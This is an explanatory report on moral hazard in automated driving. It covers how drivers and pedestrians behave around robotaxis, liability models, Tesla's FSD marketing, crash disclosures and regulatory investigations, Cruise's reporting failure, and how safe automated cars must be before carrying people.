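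A lawmaker who can set different standards for human drivers and automated cars does only slightly better than one who holds both to the same standard. The best rule is stricter with human drivers while they are the majority, and stricter with automated cars after that. While automated cars are the minority, this rule leads to slightly more crashes than equal standards would, because the lawmaker accepts some crashes to save on precautions. The paper concludes that a well-designed liability rule is crucial for preventing moral hazard, but in its simulations, once automated cars are the majority, the best rule leads the manufacturer to buy better sensors, and human drivers then take even less care.

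In another version of the model, crashes deter people from buying automated cars. A rule five times as strict with the cars as with human drivers produced the fewest crashes, at a social cost only a little above the minimum. It made the cars safer, so more people bought them, and their share of traffic reached 36 per cent, compared with 28 per cent under the opposite rule.

All these percentages depend on numbers chosen partly to ensure that the model has exactly one solution. The model also assumes that the chance of a crash depends on the sum of both sides' care. More care by the car therefore makes the driver's own care less useful, so the finding that she takes less follows largely from this assumption. The paper relates the model to real traffic using a study of 109 drivers that recorded 69 crashes among 8,295 incidents, and Waymo's 25 collisions against 9,359 occasions when its test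 cars needed human intervention. Neither comparison shows how often cars meet without trouble.

The model also leaves out driver assistance, because its authors thought including it would require a deep understanding of how people and machines interact. It therefore can't predict what drivers do when they hand control to their own cars. Di told Columbia Engineering that "human drivers may take advantage of this technology by driving carelessly". The model makes that plausible but includes no observations of how people drive near automated cars.

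### Following too closely

Rear-end crashes offer a more concrete way to study how carefully people drive, because researchers can measure how closely drivers follow and how soon they brake. *Evolutionary game theoretic approach to rear-end events on congested freeway* (Chatterjee and Davis, 2013) models drivers who repeatedly meet at random and gradually adopt whatever way of driving has served them best. In the model, when the law splits the cost of a crash evenly, a population in which everyone drives to avoid crashes is unstable. One likely reason is that a careless driver among careful ones rarely crashes and pays only half the cost when she does.

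Chatterjee also studied video of 41 waves of sudden braking on a motorway in Minneapolis. According to the University of Minnesota's *What's really behind rear-end highway crashes?*, a significant portion of drivers followed the car ahead at a gap shorter than their own reaction time. A driver who follows one second behind at 60 miles per hour and takes a second and a half to brake uses up 44 feet of stopping distance that the driver behind her would otherwise have had. She may stop in time while someone several cars back crashes. This is closer to moral hazard than most of what the Columbia model describes, because her inattention puts strangers at risk who may never find out that she contributed to the crash.

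*Legal Framework for Rear-End Crashes in Mixed-Traffic Platooning* (Chen and Di, 2023) models a line of cars in which the last two can each react in half a second or in two and a half seconds. Drivers don't literally choose a reaction time, but they can choose to look at their phones, which has a similar effect. In the model, when more of the cars ahead react quickly, the human drivers at the back choose to react more slowly.

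Chen and Di compared three liability rules. Drivers reacted more slowly under a no-fault rule, which splits the loss evenly, than under two rules that assign the loss by negligence, but only while fewer than about 30 per cent of the cars ahead were cautious. Above that share, all three rules gave the same result. If automated cars are the cautious ones, the choice of liability rule would matter least for human drivers once automated cars are common.

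### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares motorists who changed lanes ahead of a Waymo automated car with motorists who did so ahead of a nearby human-driven car. It uses nine-second recordings of real traffic from Waymo's cars, which track their own movements and those of the vehicles around them.

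| | Ahead of a Waymo (706 cases) | Ahead of a human-driven car (3,172 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The median gaps differed by nearly as much when the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds (7.51 metres against 9.25). But the closest cut-ins, under 5 metres, were rarer ahead of the Waymo, which doesn't fit the idea that people become reckless around it.

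Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, though the recordings don't show what drivers were thinking. Some drivers may deliberately take gaps they would not take in front of a person, because they know the Waymo won't speed up to keep them out. Others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and, without thinking about it, adjusted to a risk that really is lower. A third possibility, which the paper lists among its limitations, is that the Waymo keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which leaves more room to cut in.

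The paper treats the higher speed of the cars cutting in as a sign that their drivers expect the Waymo to make room. But a car that pulls in ahead at a higher speed is moving away. In 91 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the two cars were not getting closer at the moment of entry, so a short gap was less dangerous than it sounds. Some of the measurements are also hard to reconcile. The median smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry, even though the manoeuvre includes the entry. Waymo's data come from San Francisco, Phoenix and other American cities, and the company's researchers first described them in 2021, so many of these drivers were probably meeting an automated car for the first time.

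Alhuraish and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a similar pattern, Rahmati and others (2019) and Wen and others (2022). In both, people followed an automated car at a shorter distance or time gap than they followed a human driver. Crash records are harder to interpret. Goodall (2021) reports that in 73 per cent of the crashes of California's automated cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit them from behind. A car that seldom hits anything will mostly appear in the records because something hit it, so the high share is not necessarily due to carelessness by the drivers behind.

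Passengers have also noticed other drivers taking advantage of automated cars. One robotaxi user interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said "other cars dare to cut in front of it", and that it then brakes hard. But some conflicts arise because other road users can't tell what the car is about to do. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes video research on self-driving cars that stop for no visible reason, seem to wait for another car, and then start moving just as the other car does. A driver who goes around such a car may be confused or impatient rather than counting on it to brake.

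### Pedestrians and the game of chicken

For pedestrians, the best-known argument comes from Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport and cities. In a 2016 paper he compared crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians today nearly always give way to cars, even when they have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. But if an automated car has room to brake, pedestrians can cross "with impunity", as his paper puts it (quoted in The Register, 2016).

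Manufacturers could strengthen this effect by promising to pay for crashes. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google said they would accept liability for collisions involving their automated cars. To keep that promise affordable, they would have to design cars that avoid all contact with pedestrians, who would then learn that these cars always give way.

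A pedestrian who steps out in front of an automated car risks her own safety, but she also delays the passengers, and hard braking may injure them or cause a crash behind. Because these harms fall on other people, she has too little reason to avoid them. Millard-Ball expects the delays to slow automated cars in cities and perhaps discourage people from using them. According to UC Santa Cruz, he also thinks the cars may encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods designed for walking, so he does not see pedestrians' new advantage only as a problem.

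*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) simulates pedestrians who compare the time a car will take to reach them with the roughly 2.7 seconds they need to cross. These pedestrians also cross more often in front of automated cars, which tend to slow down for them. Like the Columbia model, the simulation shows what would happen if people knew how the cars behave and acted on that knowledge.

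### A car that does not always give way

One proposed solution is to make automated cars more assertive. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested such a car with real people. In their version of chicken, the car and the pedestrian approach a crossing point and repeatedly choose whether to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that neither will, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let the car go first.

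In the experiment, 27 people each crossed the path of a small automated vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, well below walking pace, and an operator on board could cut the power. The pedestrians had to take tiny steps to slow them down too. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of cases. People gave way more often as they got closer, much as the model predicts.

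The pedestrians behaved as if a collision would be no worse than losing about three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that they were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle so close, which is much less bad than being run over. But a collision at that speed would hardly have hurt, and the operator was there to prevent one. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. Their accounts are unusually direct evidence that a safeguard can make people bolder, though they come from a handful of volunteers in an artificial setting. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always gives way for comparison, so it cannot show how much the assertiveness helped.

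On a real street, the threat of being hit deters people only if it is large enough for them to notice. Suppose a pedestrian has a billion seconds (about 32 years) left to live, and waiting for a car takes ten seconds. If she cares only about time and knows the risk, a one in 100 million chance of being killed is enough to make waiting worthwhile. But nobody can perceive so small a risk, and she would see only that the cars had stopped every time.

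If the car were programmed not to brake in one encounter out of 10,000, people would soon hear about it. But no threat can deter small children, drunk people or people who have not seen the car. In 100,000 encounters with such people, the car would fail to brake about ten times.

The Columbia model also suggests that making automated cars less careful is a poor way to make people drive more carefully. When the manufacturer in the model cared mainly about saving money on sensors, human drivers became much more attentive, yet traffic was more dangerous while automated cars were a minority. But that result applies to cars that are worse at avoiding crashes. The model measures a car's care only by its sensors, so it cannot represent a well-equipped car that edges forward to claim its turn but can still stop in time.

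Soni and Fox's idea of using discomfort instead of danger suits such a car better. At low speed, the car could come close enough to make stepping out unpleasant and still brake for anyone who did. Some pedestrians would learn that the car wouldn't hit them, as the volunteers did with the operator, and then only the discomfort would deter them. The approach is also unlikely to work on fast roads, where a car that comes uncomfortably close may no longer be able to stop.

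Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars on motorways leave at least two extra metres when another vehicle is alongside, in case it cuts in. They leave it to regulators to consider whether the cars should also behave a little less predictably. The extra space would give the car more time to brake, but it would also lead to more cut-ins if long gaps encourage drivers to cut in.

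## Do manufacturers shift risk onto drivers and bystanders?

A manufacturer shifts risk when it saves money or wins sales by taking less care, and drivers or bystanders bear the resulting losses. Tesla is the best-documented case. It advertises its driver assistance as if the car could drive itself, holds the driver responsible for what happens, and blacks out much of what it reports about crashes. This conduct fits moral hazard, but the technical faults that American regulators are investigating are weaker evidence of it, because a company that paid for every crash could still sell a faulty product.

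### Why a manufacturer might take too little care

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system for city streets and motorways. American drivers pay $99 a month for it, according to Digital Trends. TTNews reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said self-driving technology will determine whether the company is worth a lot of money or "basically zero".

Customers also supply the driving data that Tesla uses to improve the software. *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, a May 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Telegraph India, describes hundreds of workers in Utah who watch video from cars running FSD, label good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers. Tesla therefore sees failures across its fleet that an owner would not see on her own trips.

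An invented example shows how this difference in knowledge can lead to too little care. An extra sensor costs $300 per car and prevents crashes that would cost $600 over the car's life. Of that $600, the buyer would bear $300, the manufacturer $120 and people outside the car $180.

| | Buyer knows what the sensor does | Buyer thinks the car is just as safe without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price she will pay | $300 | $0 |
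| Crash costs the manufacturer avoids | $120 | $120 |
| Manufacturer's total benefit | $420 | $120 |
| Cost of the sensor | $300 | $300 |
| Does the manufacturer fit it? | Yes | No |

The sensor is worth its price in both cases, but the manufacturer, which would pay only a fifth of the crash losses, fits it if the buyer is well informed and not if she is misinformed. Good information is not enough when bystanders bear most of the loss. If the buyer's share were $100 and the bystanders' $380, the manufacturer would gain only $220 from the sensor, even with a fully informed buyer, and would leave it out.

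Advertising and crash data affect how much care a manufacturer takes because they shape what buyers believe. Outsiders rarely learn why a company left out a precaution, so better evidence of moral hazard would be that the company knew of a danger and played it down, or that it took more care once carelessness became expensive.

### What the names and advertisements promise

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the US and can order recalls, asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements about FSD. Tesla used the slogan "Drives for You" on its website and stated in a footnote in smaller print that active supervision is required. It also posted that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. When a user complained that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk answered,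 "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He also promoted a video of a driver who makes espresso on the road, leans back out of reach of the steering wheel and says he could even take a nap.

NHTSA asked whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the system has. The agency also noted that the drivers in nine crashes may not have known they were responsible for stepping in. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

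Tesla's defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep* quotes Tesla's website, which says the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". By Morris and colleagues' argument, a seller who discloses known faults passes responsibility to the buyer openly. But that works only if the buyer believes the disclosure, and Tesla's own chief executive has contradicted it. The company can attract customers with his claims and cite its warnings after a crash.

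There is less evidence that the name itself makes drivers careless. In the IIHS survey of people who use driver assistance, more Super Cruise users than Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although the name "Super Cruise" doesn't suggest more automation. Months of smooth driving may mislead drivers more than the system's name does.

California passed a law in 2022 that effectively bans Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal note in a letter to NHTSA released by Markey's office (2026). Tesla still used the name Full Self-Driving in the United States in October 2026.

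Tesla has been more flexible in Europe. Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and Tesla offered to sell the system there as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Digital Trends reports that Germany now supports approving the system across the European Union, with a vote expected in December at the earliest. A new name costs very little, so Tesla could have made the same change in America. Tesla offered the change where it needed approval and kept the old name where it already had customers, which is some of the clearest evidence that its care depends on who can penalize it. But this evidence concerns only a name, and a company might keep a well-known brand for ordinary commercial reasons.

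### When the system fails

NHTSA's main investigation of FSD concerns driving in poor visibility. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA takes this step when it has found evidence of a possible defect, and it can then seek a recall or close the case. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and plans to examine six more. It also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes.

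FSD relies entirely on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Tesla added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These facts describe a faulty product, but whether they also show moral hazard depends on what Tesla knew. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It later gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in its July letter NHTSA asks for all related emails, tests and safety assessments. If Tesla's engineers had warned that cameras alone would miss stopped cars in glare, and the company had gone ahead to save money, the case would closely resemble the sensor example. The document's title is not enough to prove that, and NHTSA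 does not claim that Tesla dropped radar to cut costs.

In 2024 Tesla also changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter car is more pleasant to drive and easier to sell, but the driver bears the risk of missing the warning. The change may have been meant to improve safety, since people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests behind it.

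The timing of Tesla's repair work is just as ambiguous. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla may have acted because it had to tell a regulator, or because it had only just worked out what went wrong.

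NHTSA opened the second investigation in October 2025, into Teslas running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light, in some cases after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents occurred at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since addressed the problem there, as a careful company would once it knew about a fault.

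NHTSA has asked whether FSD makes some manoeuvres too suddenly for anyone to supervise, a question that bears more on moral hazard. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning before it moved into an opposing lane. Holding a driver responsible can encourage her to watch the road, but it cannot help her prevent a manoeuvre she has no time to stop. In such cases, the rule transfers the cost to her without making the road safer. Complaints had risen to 62 by December 2025, according to Ott, and Tesla had until 23 February 2026 to respond. Digital Trends' timeline of October 2026 lists no later step in this inquiry.

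### The Fairfield crash

On the night of 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones after an earlier fatal crash, and the Tesla drove into the closed area at motorway speed. The collision seriously injured two officers in the patrol car and caused minor injuries to the Tesla driver. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the driver, who was 22, told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on.

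Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on, though the car's data logs may show whether it was. If the driver's account is true, FSD failed to avoid a marked road closure, and the driver-monitoring system failed to keep him awake or stop the car in time. He would also be seriously to blame, because Tesla's warnings clearly rule out sleeping.

The crash alone reveals little about Tesla's motives. According to Digital Trends, Tesla discloses in its manual that the camera-based monitoring will not work in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Tesla therefore knows about a weakness that could matter at night, and owners can learn about it from the manual, though nobody has shown that it contributed to this crash. The two officers, who suffered the worst injuries, had no say in whether anyone relied on that camera.

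The highway patrol responded that technology does not relieve drivers of responsibility. That is legally sound, and Tesla takes the same position. But if a carmaker expects the police and the public to blame the driver first, it has less reason to spend money on preventing crashes. Courts can partly correct this. For example, a Florida jury has held Tesla partly responsible for an earlier Autopilot crash.

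### What Tesla discloses about crashes

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The agency publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold business secrets. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes.

In October 2025, other vehicles hit two stationary Teslas from behind in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that journalists at Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports, which confirmed that a driver assistance system was engaged. Tesla had redacted the crash descriptions, the software version and the field for the system's operating area, so readers cannot tell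 whether the software stopped the car, the driver did, or something broke. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in similarly redacted records.

The secrecy extends to approvals and investigations. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. According to Land Line, nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the poor-visibility inquiry were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

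Some secrecy is defensible. A software version or a map of operating limits could help a competitor, and NHTSA still receives the full reports, so the redactions hide information only from the public. It is harder to justify treating a plain account of how a car came to be standing in the middle lane as a trade secret. As in the sensor example, buyers can't tell a safer system from a less safe one without the redacted information, so they won't pay more for the safer one, and Tesla has less reason to provide it.

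An official report that a system was engaged does not prove that it caused the crash. In July 2026 the NTSB confirmed that the driver in another fatal Tesla crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The driver's inputs may be the cause of such a crash. Fuller reports would sometimes clear Tesla, but its redactions make those cases as hard to recognise as the ones in which the software was at fault.

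### How safe Tesla claims to be

Tesla withholds details of individual crashes but publishes favourable totals. Its finance chief has claimed that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85 per cent fewer crashes. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters considered the figures misleading marketing.

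The main problem is that Tesla compares different kinds of crash. For its own cars, it counts crashes in which an airbag inflated. For human drivers, it uses federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are less severe. This makes human drivers look worse, and the senators point out that a federal figure for airbag crashes was available. Jacobs writes in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* that the gap narrows significantly with comparable data.

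Tesla also compares its cars, which are about four years old on average, with a much older national fleet. Newer cars from any maker have better brakes, warnings and automatic emergency braking. And drivers choose when to use FSD. If they use it on easy roads and take over in difficult traffic, it will have fewer crashes per mile even if it drives no better than they do.

Critics also object that Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. This matters less than the other flaws, because a car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 500 feet in five seconds, so Tesla's count still includes most crashes in which a driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. A longer window would include more crashes in which FSD left the driver in a dangerous position, but also more that the driver caused after taking over. Missing data may be a more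 serious problem, since a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would report it.

Tesla's figures can't establish whether FSD is safer than ordinary driving, or by how much, though none of this shows that it is more dangerous. Tesla has the mileage and crash records needed for a fair comparison, but NHTSA does not require it to publish them. Tesla chose the more flattering federal category when a closer match existed. That choice is better evidence of moral hazard than a crash is, because it was a decision about what buyers would believe.

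### Testing on public roads

Tesla long sold FSD as a "beta", a term for software still under test, while it learned from customers' trips. Owners have agreed to test the software and get early access in return, unlike the people around them. But learning from mistakes on real roads can save lives later, and no manufacturer could find every fault on a closed track. Whether the practice is careless depends on how well the company controls the danger in the meantime.

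Richman (2026) reports in *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* that Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's tests in Houston, is suing the company over what he calls severe, systemic defects in its safety oversight. Kenney (2026) adds in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* that Medrano alleges extreme understaffing and overworked operators who had to run tests around the clock. If he is right, Tesla saved on wages while people on Houston's roads carried the risk, much as happened when Uber tested in Tempe. However, these are the claims of a manager whom Tesla dismissed.

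On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over the driving. American manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. On the day service began, NHTSA announced in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine how Tesla had certified the Cybercab. It then demanded sworn answers by 30 September, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). One standard still requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla has no exemption from such rules, though Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox applied for one.

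A missing brake pedal does not make a car dangerous if nobody on board is supposed to brake. The dispute concerns moral hazard only because self-certification lets the company make the first judgement, and the company profits if that judgement is favourable. Removing the driver also removes one way to shift risk, since Tesla can no longer blame a person for not watching. That ought to make Tesla more careful, at least if it expects to pay for crashes. NHTSA is also considering a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the four reported incidents involved no crashes.

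### Cruise and the missing minute

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, showed how a manufacturer can shift risk when there is no driver to blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, that poor internet connections had interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. In 2024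 Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

The Cruise car pulled over because of a software fault. Cruise left the maneuver out of its reports, which was moral hazard in a fairly strict sense, because the company could keep running the rest of its fleet with the same fault while pedestrians bore the danger. Unlike Tesla's redactions, which keep buyers and the public uninformed, Cruise's omission misled the agency that could have stopped its cars.

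The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. It halted driverless operations across the country within days, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. A manufacturer that weighed only the fines against the cost of grounding its fleet might still hide a fault, but the risk of losing its permits gives it a strong reason to report one.

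## How safe must an automated car be before it may carry people?

There is no agreed threshold, but most proposals compare the car with a human driver. In 2017, a German government commission proposed that automated cars must cause less harm overall than human drivers do. British law sets a stricter standard, the safety of a careful and competent driver, and some people want the cars to be nearly perfect before they carry anyone. A strict threshold may lead to more deaths if people keep crashing while they wait for better cars, but a lax one lets companies sell cars that injure people who never agreed to the risk.

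### Better than which driver?

The German test comes from *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by the Ethics Commission, whose members included lawyers, philosophers and car-industry executives. Its second rule allows a state to license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. If the cars meet this test, the risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep them off the road. Introducing the cars may even be a moral duty if they could prevent enough harm, though the commission doubts that a state should force anyone to use them.

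The rule does not specify which human drivers to compare the cars with. The obvious choice is the average driver, but that average includes drunk drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, gives a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for American roads and notes that drunkenness plays a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If sober people drove nearly all the miles and had only the other 59 per cent of the deaths, their rate would be about 0.64. A car 10 per cent safer than average would have a rate of 0.98, so a sober driver who switched to it would increase her risk by about half. This estimate is crude, because drink does not cause every crash in which someone has been drinking. Even so, a car could pass the German test and still be a bad choice for a careful driver.

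Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* aims for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer with them than without them. The second aim is close to the German test, and the first is stricter. Neither applies yet, because before authorising any car the transport minister must write a statement of safety principles and get both Houses of Parliament to approve it. The public consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

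The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which would compare the car with a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. The British department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets it.

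An advantage of this method is that examiners can judge a car's behaviour before it goes on sale. But the method assumes that cars that drive well in tests will also crash less. The department accepts that automated cars may bring risks that human drivers do not. For example, a car could do well in every test and still try to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco.

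Some respondents to the department's earlier questions wanted a higher standard. The law commissions that prepared the Act had considered requiring cars to be as safe as a driver who is never at fault for an accident. The department cites a DG Cities report that found a standard above "careful and competent" could considerably increase public support. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody has defined one in measurable terms, and because the cars would arrive later. It also wanted to stay in line with a draft United Nations regulation, which would require the safety of a "competent and careful human driver". One respondent warned that if automated cars drive too cautiously, the people around them may drive more aggressively.

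### The case for early release

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents the best-known argument against a very high threshold. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures. Two of them show the argument clearly:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
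| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures, and over the short term in most of them.

The first cars, sold in 2020, contribute little to the difference because they are few and only slightly safer than human drivers. But in the early-release future, cars are about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late-release cars go on sale. The argument therefore depends on the claim that cars improve mainly through wide use. If companies can make cars equally safe with small fleets, a strict threshold would delay the benefits by much less than 20 years.

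By Waymo's own figures, its fleet of about 4,000 robotaxis has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which suggests that automated cars may be able to become much safer than people. But these cars learned partly on public streets, so their record supports releasing cars gradually more than keeping them off the road until they are nearly perfect.

Kalra accepts that early harm could also turn the public against the technology, and says a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. Cruise's shutdown followed a single crash, though the way the company reported the crash also played a part. Kalra thinks the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and states that he did not influence the research.

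Adding up lives also fails to distinguish a passenger, who chose the risk, from a cyclist on the same street, who did not. The Ethics Commission puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, so it would probably reject cars that are at first more dangerous than human drivers, even if they would save more lives later.

The commission also offers a way to justify imposing risks without everyone's consent, although it was discussing how to program cars for unavoidable crashes. It compares such programming to vaccination. A measure that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in each person's interest beforehand, even though it may harm a few. By this reasoning, the cyclist has little to complain about if automated cars make her safer, but she has a strong complaint if they make her less safe for the benefit of passengers.

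Total deaths can fall even as the risk to one group of road users rises. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 35 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by a quarter, so the balance of risks is positive, but pedestrians are a third more likely to die. Under a principle in the British draft, automated cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That wording allows some increase, and a regulator would have to decide how much.

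### Why proof takes so many miles

Human drivers cause an enormous number of deaths in total but very few per mile, which makes it hard to show that a car causes fewer. Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as American drivers, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is about *e* raised to the power of minus the number of deaths expected over that distance. When three deaths are expected, the probability of none is *e*⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The distance at which this happens is

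*n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles*

If a fleet drives about 275 million miles without a death, its makers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and even a safe fleet can easily have one. A fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent below the human rate would have only a 9 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If its rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, it would still have at least one death over that distance almost half the time.

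Small improvements take far longer to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that it causes 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile. At its current rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 55 years. The same test for reported injuries takes only 161 million miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

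The human benchmark also changes over time. US traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. This rate includes motorcycles and every kind of road, so it is a poor benchmark for robotaxis on city streets.

A company cannot prove before launch, by test driving alone, that its cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, other tests and pilot schemes, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Some passengers and bystanders will be exposed to a car before anyone knows its death rate.

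### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, including 55 fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These figures imply that its cars were in about 180 injury crashes, about three of them serious or fatal, and that human drivers would have had about 58 serious or fatal crashes over the same distance.

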